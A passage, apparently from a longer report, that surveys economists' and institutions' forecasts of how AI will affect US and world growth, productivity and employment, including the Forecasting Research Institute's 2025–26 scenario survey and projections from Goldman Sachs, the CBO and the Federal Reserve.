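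Acemoglu moved the other way. In 2023 he was uncertain, writing that there was no evidence that firms could use large language models effectively in production. Between the two polls he published his low estimate of AI's effect. In its summary of the second poll, the Center counted him among the minority who thought a substantial increase unlikely. His comment still began with "Huge uncertainty", and he argued that the applications needed for substantial growth did not exist yet and would take time to perfect and adopt.

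His change of vote may mean less than it appears to, because panellists sometimes vote to make a point. In an older Clark Center poll, *Innovation and Growth*, he disagreed, with a confidence score of 10, that future innovation would be too weak to sustain historical growth rates. Yet he wrote that the right answer was "uncertain", and that he had chosen "disagree" to emphasise that the idea of running out of innovations had little basis.

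Maskin, still unsure about timing, wrote in late 2025 that economists generally agreed AI would help growth but that there was considerable uncertainty about when. Pete Klenow of Stanford, who was uncertain in 2023, commented only that stock market investors seemed to expect a substantial increase. Nordhaus and Eichengreen took part again without commenting, and the Center's summary does not give their votes. Syverson, who did not take part in the 2023 poll, expected substantial gains but thought statistics would probably understate them at first, in line with his J-curve.

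### Polls with more answer options

In May 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, two European research organisations, asked their panel how AI would affect world growth over the coming decade. Of the 27 economists who answered, about 64% expected growth of 4–6% a year and the other 36% expected no significant effect (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*), so nobody predicted growth above 6%.

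The organisers gave the average for recent decades as 4%, so the range of 4–6% could mean an extra two points a year or almost nothing. Robert Kollmann of the Université Libre de Bruxelles expected a boost of around 0.5 and no change in the long-term trend. Reis, also on this panel, said that "not confident" was the most relevant part of his answer.

The same panel answered a question about unemployment in rich countries. Of 29 economists, 63% expected AI to have no effect over the decade, 27% thought it could raise unemployment, and two thought it could lower it. Michael Wickens of Cardiff and York expected the number of jobs to stay the same and people to work fewer hours, as they had after earlier improvements in technology.

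The World Economic Forum surveys chief economists, mostly from companies and international organisations. In 2025, 81% of them expected AI to add between 0 and 10 percentage points to world GDP over the next decade, according to *Chief Economists Caution on Trade Policy Shocks, AI Risks, and Growth*. Even the top of that range works out to slightly less than one point a year. But the range includes both Acemoglu's estimate and one more than five times as large.

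By January 2026 the chief economists expected meaningful productivity gains from AI in the biggest economies within a year or two, according to Grosskurth and Di Battista's *Chief economists have clear ideas about where AI will boost productivity*. The article doesn't give the number of economists or the share who held this view. It also cites Gregory Daco, chief economist at the accounting and consulting firm EY, who expected most of the gains within three to five years, sooner than people had previously thought. EY estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by a total of 1.5–3% over ten years, or 0.15 to 0.3 points a year. Economists can thus become more optimistic about the timing of the gains while still expecting them to be small.

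Two polls by the *Financial Times* in early 2026 covered AI's economic effects less directly. Semafor's *Economists expect AI to boost US productivity* (2026) reports that only 21% of 183 respondents in China, Europe and the United States thought America's productivity lead would shrink. The question was about America's position relative to other countries, and AI was only part of the reason for the answers.

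The newspaper ran the other poll with the Clark Center in February, after a claim by Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve. Warsh had argued that AI would raise productivity so much that the central bank could cut interest rates without causing inflation. Top academics had dismissed this, according to the newspaper's report, quoted in the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Of the 45 economists who took part, 58% thought AI's likely effect on inflation would be 0.2% or less, according to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026). That answer is compatible with fast growth, because output can grow quickly without changing inflation if investment in data centres raises demand as fast as AI raises supply.

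The National Association for Business Economics (NABE), whose American members mostly work outside universities, asked about the shortest period, the next three to five years. Its *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) covers 152 members, who answered between 29 January and 9 February. Of these, 74% expected AI to raise productivity growth "moderately" over that period, 12% expected a significant boost, and 11% expected little or no effect.

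The answer options explain much of the difference between this result and the Clark Center's, which looks far less optimistic. The business economists could choose a middle option, and most did. Clark Center panellists who expected a moderate increase had to decide whether to call it substantial. The label of the middle option is also unclear, because the charts NABE (2026) released with the survey have "modestly" instead of "moderately". The options in the chart refer to productivity, while its title refers to productivity growth, so respondents who expected a one-time gain could have chosen the same answer as those who expected lasting faster growth.

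The business economists were more worried about jobs than the European panel had been in 2023, although the two groups answered different questions. Within three to five years, 48% expected AI to reduce American employment modestly, 7% expected a significant reduction, and 14% expected an increase. These answers suggest that at most 7% expected a rapid transformation like the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues later published. That scenario includes a surge in unemployment, so anyone who expected it should have chosen a significant effect on both productivity and employment.

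## The 2025–26 survey that asked economists for numbers

Karger and colleagues asked economists how fast the economy would grow if AI reached a stated level of ability, which none of the polls above recorded. Respondents forecast American growth around 2030 and 2050, first taking every possible course of AI into account, then separately assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with academic co-authors from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, with a grant from Coefficient Giving. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted that the results would remain the best estimates available for some time.

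### Who took part

The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, completed the survey. Removing those who did not meet the study's criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at companies that build or apply leading models and 25 on AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations. The survey also included 38 superforecasters, who have a tested record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public.

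To qualify, most economists needed a doctorate, a job as an economist in an OECD country, and either 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. The final group included 24 specialists in the economics of AI and 43 in growth and technology. The researchers also invited every Nobel laureate in economics, all past and present members of the Clark Center's US panel, and 200 of the highest-ranked authors at American institutions. They hoped to recruit 50 of these well-known economists, but only two took part, so the survey and the Clark Center polls have almost no respondents in common.

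One reason may be that the questionnaire took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts received $100 an hour, and superforecasters received $60. Members of the public got a flat $30, later raised to $40. The researchers also offered prizes for the most insightful written explanations, but none for accuracy.

Compared with everyone invited, the economists who took part were younger and more often European (60% against 41%). The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to people from under-represented regions and levels of experience. This lowered the economists' median forecast of growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, but left their overall forecast at 2.5%. The weighting could not correct for differences in interest, and AI specialists made up 35% of participants but only 22% of the economists invited.

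### Three levels of AI in 2030

The scenarios cover what AI can do at the end of 2030 but not how widely people use it. AI counts as having an ability only if it is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, but makes few discoveries | Largely autonomous laboratories improve solar cells and fusion parts | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
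| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all of those that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept, with normal editing | Prize-winning novels, with AI agents also running the publishing company |
| Robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than people | Do the dishes in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |
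| **Average probability** | | | |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Even the slow scenario required AI to improve. A quiz in the questionnaire cited a figure from METR, which evaluates AI systems: in August 2025, the longest software tasks that AI could complete more than half the time took people a little over two hours. The jobs in the slow scenario are about three and a half times as long, and the longest in the moderate scenario are about 17 times as long, although METR's tasks are not typical freelance work.

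Economists' forecasts varied widely around the averages. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10%. The wording of the question may have lowered that figure, because respondents were estimating the chance that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice at the end of 2030. Someone who expected a third of the panel to choose "rapid" could still have thought it unlikely to be the most common choice.

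### The forecasts

Respondents forecast average growth over two five-year periods, 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049. They also forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, at the start of 2030 and 2050. The table gives each group's median.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP growth per year** | | | | |
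| 2025–29, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–29, rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–49, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–49, rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| **TFP growth per year** | | | | |
| 2025–29, unconditional | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2025–29, rapid | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2045–49, unconditional | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 2045–49, rapid | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
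| **Labour force participation** | | | | |
| 2030, unconditional | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 2030, rapid | 59.1% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| 2050, rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is slightly above the 2.4% in 2025 and higher than most official baseline forecasts. Under rapid progress, they expected 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, a pace the American economy last sustained for a decade from 1992 to 2001. The economy would then be worth $54.7 trillion by 2050 instead of $43.7 trillion, a gain of 25%. Growth of 3.5% is still far below explosive growth, which means a tenfold acceleration.

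In the rapid scenario, the economists expected output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, faster than GDP, because fewer people would work. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050. They took the difference in labour force participation between the rapid scenario (55.0%) and the slow one (59.2%) and applied it to about 270 million adults. The summary quoted by Marginal Revolution applies the 10 million figure to the whole fall in participation from today's level, but much of that fall comes from ageing and other causes.

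The dates of the growth forecasts also leave a large gap. The first period ends a year before AI reaches the level described in the rapid scenario, so the 3.3% forecast covers only growth before that point. The second begins 14 years after AI reaches that level, and nobody gave a figure for 2030 to 2044. Ten years of 10% growth in that interval would make the economy 2.6 times as large without appearing in either forecast. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters who took part, quotes an economist who expected growth to be fastest while industries adopt AI and to fall once they have finished. If the boom came between 2040 and 2045, the economist wrote, growth in the following five years would probably be much lower. The survey cannot show how many others expected a boom in the missing years.

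### The chance of growth above 10%

Respondents also gave a low forecast, which they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high forecast, which they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The ranges below run from each group's median low forecast to its median high forecast. The researchers combined all the forecasts in each group to estimate the probability that growth exceeds 10% a year.

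| 2045–49 | Range, unconditional | Range, rapid | Chance of growth above 10%, unconditional | Chance of growth above 10%, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.4% to 5.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 1.2% to 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% to 5.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 1.0% to 5.0% | 2.5% to 7.1% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

For 2025 to 2029, the chance of growth above 10% is practically zero in every group. Under rapid progress it is 1.5% for economists, 2.0% for the public, 3.4% for superforecasters and 3.5% for AI experts.

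These probabilities are probably too low, because the researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's three forecasts, and bell curves allow very little chance of extreme outcomes. They also capped extreme forecasts at 10% so that a few people would not dominate the results. For example, the superforecasters gave rapid progress a 12.6% chance, and growth above 10% a 5.6% chance if rapid progress occurred. Together, these imply at least a 0.7% chance of such growth overall, but the fitted curves give 0.4%. Correcting errors of this size would still leave the economists' overall figure at a few per cent at most.

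Most of that 5% chance must come from a minority of respondents with much higher forecasts, because a bell curve fitted to the economists' median forecasts for the rapid scenario gives well under a 1% chance of growth above 10%. AI experts were more divided. A quarter of them expected growth of at least 10% in the late 2040s if progress was rapid, and a quarter expected at least 5.5% without assuming any particular rate of progress.

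Economists thought a collapse in employment was more likely than double-digit growth. Under rapid progress, their combined forecasts give roughly a one-in-seven chance that less than 45% of adults will be in the labour force by 2050. They also expected workers' share of national income to fall from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, the largest share since 1939. If transformative AI is defined by its effects on society as well as on growth, some of these economists may have expected it even though their growth forecasts do not show it.

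### Why they expected capable AI but ordinary growth

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet expected growth to stay almost where it was, because their median forecasts were no higher than 3.5% even with rapid progress. For 2025 to 2029, the medians were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. For the late 2040s, the medians were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5%, with a weighted average of 2.6%.

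In their written explanations, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. Many cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Consistent with this reasoning, they expected generative AI to assist 10% of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3% in 2024, and 40% by 2050. If AI progress was rapid, they expected 24% in 2030 and 62% by 2050.

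Slow adoption explains only part of the caution, because the economists also expected little growth from the AI that people do use. In the substantial scenario that Korinek and colleagues built for the Anthropic Institute, people use AI for 12% of all work by 2030, and growth averages about 3.6% a year from 2025 to 2029. In their extreme scenario, the share is 30% and growth averages about 7.9%. The surveyed economists forecast 3.3% growth with AI assisting 24% of working hours. An hour with light help from AI counts as assisted, so the measures differ, but the gap is large.

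Economists also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of AI's benefits. These are good reasons to forecast modest growth overall. They are weaker reasons for why economists expected growth to be only 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, since most of these problems would exist in both cases.

Shortages of electricity, chips and data centres better explain the small difference before 2030. One economist wrote that power plants and robots "need to be built first". Fifteen years later, such shortages would be a much weaker constraint, especially if robots could do factory and household work better than people. The historical lags might still apply, because a delay as long as the microprocessor's (about 24 years) starting in 2030 would end after the survey's last forecast.

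Some respondents forecast low growth in the rapid scenario because they worried that powerful AI could lead to mass withdrawal from work, social unrest, war or a loss of control over AI. One economist thought such a catastrophe could cut growth to zero.

The fifth of all respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Others in this group doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world, according to the institute's summary of the survey.

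### Whether economists disagree about AI or about economics

After a conference on the future of AI, Cunningham (2025) complained in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that most academic forecasts of AI's economic effects assume it will stop improving. Karger and colleagues quote his explanation for why published forecasts differ so much: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differ mainly about how quickly AI's abilities will grow, and less about its present economic impact, how fast firms will adopt it, or how easily it can replace human work.

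Karger and his co-authors tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of a set of forecasts among its causes. They had fitted two bell curves to each economist's forecasts, one unconditional and one for rapid progress. From these curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they calculated the economist's implied forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They left out a minority of economists whose answers were inconsistent.

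The researchers then combined the forecasts in a simulation. Each run picked a scenario, rapid or not, using the group's average probabilities. It then picked an economist at random and drew a growth rate from that economist's curve for the scenario. Many runs produced a wide spread of growth rates, which the researchers divided into four parts.

| Why the growth rates differ | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
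|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Economists disagree about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty, which is irrelevant to Cunningham's claim. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the spread, about fifty times the 0.3% that comes from disagreement about the chance of rapid progress. The summary that Marginal Revolution quoted attributes 5.2% to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but nearly all of that is individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

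The calculation gives such a small figure for pace because economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth before 2030. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more, but that 13-point difference changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. By comparison, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

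If economists had expected rapid progress to add 20 percentage points to growth, the same disagreement about its probability would have changed their forecasts by almost 3 points. An example in the paper's appendix shows that the method could have supported Cunningham. In it, one imaginary forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. For this pair, disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the spread and disagreement about effects for only 3%.

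### Whether the survey can settle it

The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about the pace of AI progress as disagreement about AI's effects. This matters because economists disagreed more about the chance of slow progress than about the chance of rapid progress. But the error is small, because growth before 2030 is only 0.6 points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one. A rough calculation from the medians suggests that separating the two scenarios would raise the share of the spread in growth forecasts due to disagreement about pace from 0.3% to between 1% and 2%, still far below the share due to disagreement about effects.

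The figure for effects also includes disagreements unrelated to AI. Of the 16.1%, 10.5 points come from the combined slow and moderate case, where economists may differ about trade or immigration as much as about technology. The other 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario, which is a large contribution for a scenario with a 14% probability and still almost twenty times the figure for pace. So the finding holds for growth up to 2029 despite both objections.

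This conclusion is much less secure for the late 2040s. The scenarios stop in 2030, so respondents had to decide for themselves what AI would be able to do over the next two decades. Suppose two economists both assume rapid progress to 2030, but one expects AI to stall afterwards and the other expects it to keep improving. The calculation counts the whole difference between their growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's economic effects, even though they disagree about its progress after 2030.

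On Bayesian Investor, for example, the choice of scenario made little difference to the author's forecast for 2050. The author expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenario, perhaps a couple of years apart.

Karger and his co-authors accept that respondents may have read the scenarios differently, which would weaken their case against Cunningham. They think these differences had a limited effect because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That is a reasonable answer for 2030, but it does not cover different assumptions about later years.

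Bayesian Investor also doubts that anyone can separate AI's abilities from the speed of its adoption over such a long period. AI that could found and run companies would not have to wait for established firms to retrain staff and reorganise, so a belief about adoption would partly be a belief about what AI can do. This is a strong objection to applying the history of electricity to the rapid scenario, in which AI agents already manage a publishing company as well as highly competent chief executives would.

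Cunningham was also explaining a different set of forecasts, the published estimates, which run from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. According to AI Frontiers, that gap is worth nearly a quadrillion dollars of output by 2035. The survey includes few people near the top of that range, so it can show why these economists disagreed, but not why Acemoglu's estimate is so far from the GATE model's.

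Cunningham's table of published forecasts partly supports him. The two largest figures, 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI takes over all or most work, while the lowest come from estimates based on early language models. But pace does not explain all the differences, because Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu over the same ten years and got a result ten times as large.

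The survey is further evidence against a purely technological explanation. Korinek and Suh's model produces growth of about 18% a year once AI can do every task. The surveyed economists were asked to imagine AI and robots that surpass people at most tasks by 2030, and they forecast 3.5% for the late 2040s. The model's AI is more capable, which matters because even a few remaining human tasks can hold growth back. But to get from 18% to 3.5%, the economists would have to believe in very strong bottlenecks or very slow adoption, and both are beliefs about economics.

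### Who stayed away, and what has changed since

The low response rate is a particular problem for the comparison with AI experts. The researchers' list of people in the AI industry had 2,209 entries, including some duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. Bayesian Investor had expected AI experts to forecast growth in 2050 five or ten times higher than they did, and suspects that those who saw the greatest effects of AI in their own work were the least willing to spend a day on a questionnaire. Karger and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have missed the most extreme views in the industry. The small sample also makes the experts' forecasts imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for their median growth forecast under rapid progress in the late 2040s runs from 3.5% to 7.0%, so the true gap with economists could be anything from negligible to very large.

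Respondents may also have relied too heavily on past trends. The screen on which they entered their forecasts prominently displayed historical data, which the researchers list as a possible reason the forecasts were so moderate. The blogger Bayesian Investor makes the same criticism and expects many of the forecasts to prove too cautious by a factor of about ten. In a similar survey in February 2026, the blogger forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate the economy would grow more than 250-fold in 20 years, compared with about 1.6-fold at the economists' 2.5%. The blogger gave the slow scenario only a 3% chance and expected AI's effects on the whole economy to start becoming obvious around early 2030.

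The survey closed in February 2026, so its forecasts don't reflect AI progress since then. Economists' views on the pace of progress may already have been changing. That month, economists on the institute's standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Karger and colleagues report that the median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5% up to 2030.

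## Forecasts by banks, budget offices and international bodies

Some institutions that publish baseline forecasts have also estimated how much AI could raise productivity once people use it widely. Such an estimate can be several times larger than AI's contribution to the same institution's baseline, which includes only the gains its economists expect by a given year.

### Goldman Sachs's two figures

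In 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the American investment bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could eventually automate about 25% of work tasks in rich countries and 10–20% in emerging economies. The bank said this could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth if adoption became widespread over ten years.

When the bank included AI in its growth forecasts that October, AI's contribution was much smaller. Bloomberg's Anstey reported the figures below. The last column is the forecast minus AI's contribution.

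| Economy | Year | AI's contribution | Forecast growth | Growth without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2027 | 0.1 points | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| United States | 2034 | 0.4 points | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Euro area | 2034 | 0.3 points | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Japan | 2033 | 0.3 points | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| China | 2034 | 0.2 points | 3.2% | 3.0% |

If AI's contribution to annual US growth rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points over the eight years to the end of 2034, the economy will then be about 2% larger than it would have been without AI. A contribution of 1.5 points a year over the same period would make it about 12% larger.

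The main link between the two figures is the speed of adoption. Suppose AI raises output by 15% once the whole economy uses it. If a tenth of the economy adopts it each year, annual growth is 1.5 percentage points higher for ten years. If only 1% adopts it in a given year, growth that year is 0.15 points higher. Adoption usually starts slowly, so forecasters can expect the full 15% gain and still add almost nothing to their growth forecasts for the first few years.

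Briggs and Kodnani expected broad adoption in the United States to speed up only in the second half of the 2020s. The productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers had come only after about half of the affected businesses were using them. Business surveys also suggested that executives expected AI to have little effect within three years but much more within ten.

Briggs and Kodnani gave two other reasons for the smaller figure. First, growth forecasts already assume that technology will keep improving, and investment in information technology had been the main driver of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years. Adding all of AI's gains to that trend would count some progress twice. Second, productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop, except after rare breaks such as the industrial revolution. The bank counted only three such breaks since the 1500s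 and did not expect AI to cause another. Briggs and Kodnani called the more extreme predictions about AI "very premature".

Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) puts potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain, at 2.1% a year from 2025 to 2029 and 2.3% in the early 2030s. The forecast for the early 2030s had hardly changed since 2023, when the bank expected growth to reach 2.3% a few years later, in 2034.

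The sources of growth had changed more than the total. The bank expected tighter immigration policy to reduce the labour force's contribution to about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next few years, from 0.8 points since 2019. It expected productivity to grow 1.7% a year until 2029 and 1.9% afterwards, up from 1.2% before the pandemic. An institution can therefore become more optimistic about technology without raising its GDP forecast if it also expects the labour force to grow more slowly.

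The bank had also changed how it treated the extreme case. In October 2025 its economist Manuel Abecasis called artificial general intelligence one of the main upside risks to the forecast. He wrote that it could greatly accelerate productivity growth and eventually make people unnecessary for knowledge work. He gave no probability or date, and the central forecast of 2.3% does not include this scenario.

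In its November 2026 outlook, Goldman Sachs forecast American growth of 2.4% in 2027, according to a Chinese news summary, 东方财富网's *高盛2027年经济展望* (2026). That is 0.4 percentage points above its 2023 forecast for the same year. But growth in a single year also depends on energy prices and interest rates, so the difference does not measure how much more the bank now expects from AI.

The same outlook named AI as the main driver of business investment in 2027, as Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) also reported. However, Goldman Sachs estimates that about $600 billion of yearly AI investment directly adds only about 0.1 percentage points to US GDP growth, according to a Taiwanese news report, *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (方, 2026). Much of the money is spent on imported chips and servers, which count towards other countries' GDP.

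Goldman's economists expected this effect to peak around the end of 2026, when capital spending by the largest cloud companies would reach about 1.5% of GDP. Investment raises growth only while it is increasing. Once it levels off, the economy stays larger, but faster growth has to come from how people use the equipment. The 0.1 points from building data centres is therefore separate from the 0.1 points of productivity that the bank had forecast for 2027.

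*The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), by the consulting firm McKinsey, estimated that the technology could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2040, depending on how fast firms adopted it and whether workers made good use of the time they saved. It did not include a baseline forecast. Unusually, McKinsey also gave dates, expecting machines to take over half of today's work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, about a decade earlier than it had previously estimated. This uncertainty about timing is a good reason for the wide range in the growth estimate.

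### The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides the US Congress with non-partisan budget projections, published its first report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, in December 2024 at the request of the House Budget Committee. The committee's summary quotes a comparison between AI and the steam engine and electrification (House Budget Committee, 2024). CBO thus acknowledged that AI might transform society, which comes close to the definition of transformative AI. But its analysis was qualitative, and the report describes the size and timing of the effects on the federal budget as uncertain.

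By February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had added to its baseline an assumption that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). CBO has not published a figure for later years.

CBO's assumption applies only to businesses outside farming, which make up about 75% of the economy, so the direct effect on GDP is less than 0.1 points. But higher productivity also encourages investment. Dynan and her co-authors calculate that an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth would make GDP about 5% higher after ten years. Scaling that result to CBO's assumption gives an increase of about 1%, close to Acemoglu's estimate of 1.16%, which many economists consider low.

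CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. It projects that potential growth will average 2.1% until 2030 and 1.8% afterwards, because output per worker will grow more slowly in the 2030s. Goldman Sachs also expected 2.1% in the late 2020s, but expected it to rise to 2.3% after that. The two institutions disagree about whether growth will speed up or slow down around when many technologists expect AI to become extremely capable.

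CBO (2026) takes AI into account, but its forecast for growth after 2026 is generally the same as in its January 2025 projections, because some changes raised growth and others lowered it. In the later years, wider use of generative AI speeds up productivity growth, while an ageing population limits the supply of workers.

Douglas Elmendorf, one of Dynan's co-authors, ran CBO from 2009 to 2015. He told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence" if he were writing a forecast now, though he didn't think anybody could know the right figure.

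CBO may be moving in the same direction. Its director, Phillip Swagel, said at a conference in October 2026 that the agency had detected an increase in TFP growth. Its next forecasts, due in early 2027, would include its views on AI and show stronger growth, according to Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*. Swagel gave no new figure for AI. He estimated that real growth would have to reach 5–6% a year to stop federal debt rising faster than the economy, and thought it probably implausible that growth alone could achieve this. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, growth is that high in 2029.

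### The White House and the Federal Reserve

The Trump administration expected the economy to grow 3.0% a year, while CBO expected 1.8%, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026). At the administration's rate, the economy would be about 12% larger after ten years than at CBO's. According to Lawder and Cowan (2026), officials had predicted growth of 3–4% in 2026 and said it could top 6% in the first quarter, as investment in factories and data centres rose.

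CBO had published an upbeat AI scenario that was not its forecast. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reports that the White House economic team believed in this scenario and expected an AI "productivity miracle", together with deregulation, to raise growth and reduce debt.

To close the whole gap between 1.8% and 3.0% on its own, AI would need to add about 1.2 points a year to TFP growth on top of the 0.1 that CBO assumes, based on the relationship that Dynan and her co-authors calculate. The total would be thirteen times CBO's assumption but within the 1 to 1.5 points that Syverson attributes to earlier general-purpose technologies. The administration's forecast is thus optimistic but has precedents, and the growth it implies is only a tenth of the explosive rate.

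Past productivity growth in the United States is a reason to doubt that such a boom would last. American Action Forum notes that productivity growth has averaged 2.2% a year since 1948 and that its longest run at 3% or more was 12 months. CBO assumed that growth would return to historical norms or slightly less, while Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said a boom was already under way.

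In May 2026 Hassett forecast growth of 5% in 2027. The economist Menzie Chinn later compared this forecast and the administration's budget forecast with two surveys of private forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters and the *Wall Street Journal*'s April survey. *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Chinn, 2026) shows that by August GDP was following the average forecast in the *Journal*'s survey. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that growth then rose from an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter to 3.4% in the third. One strong quarter does little to support a forecast of 5% for a whole year, especially when a surge in investment contributed to that quarter's growth.

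The Federal Reserve's forecasts were closer to CBO's. In December 2025 its policymakers' median projection was growth of 2.3% in 2026 and 1.8% in the longer run. In September 2026 economists at the San Francisco Fed still put trend growth at 2%, although productivity growth had picked up (Li 2026, *SF FedViews*). Their estimate was slightly below the previous year's growth of 2.1%, so faster productivity growth had not yet led them to expect faster growth overall.

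Kevin Warsh, the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, was more optimistic and based his case for lower interest rates on an AI boom. Lawder and Cowan point out that CBO's small figure for AI weakens that case. A larger figure might weaken it too, because CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth does.

A scenario from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, helps explain the disagreement. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro and colleagues treated AI as a permanent rise in productivity that differs between industries. Output rose in both the short and the long run. Inflation fell at first if households and firms did not foresee the gains, but rose immediately if they did, because they spent more in advance. Warsh's argument fits the first case better. The data-centre boom looks more like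 the second, since companies are already spending heavily on gains they expect later.

The main American forecasts are close together, apart from those of the administration.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | American growth |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | October 2023 | 2.0% in 2027, 2.3% in 2034 |
| Goldman Sachs | October 2025 | 2.1% a year to 2029, 2.3% in the early 2030s |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | December 2025 | 2.3% in 2026, 1.8% in the longer run |
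| CBO | February 2026 | 2.2% in 2026, then 1.8% a year to 2036 |
| White House | Early 2026 | 3.0% a year |
| Hassett | May 2026 | 5% in 2027 |
| San Francisco Fed | September 2026 | Trend of 2% a year |
| Goldman Sachs | November 2026 | 2.4% in 2027 |

### Britain and the world economy

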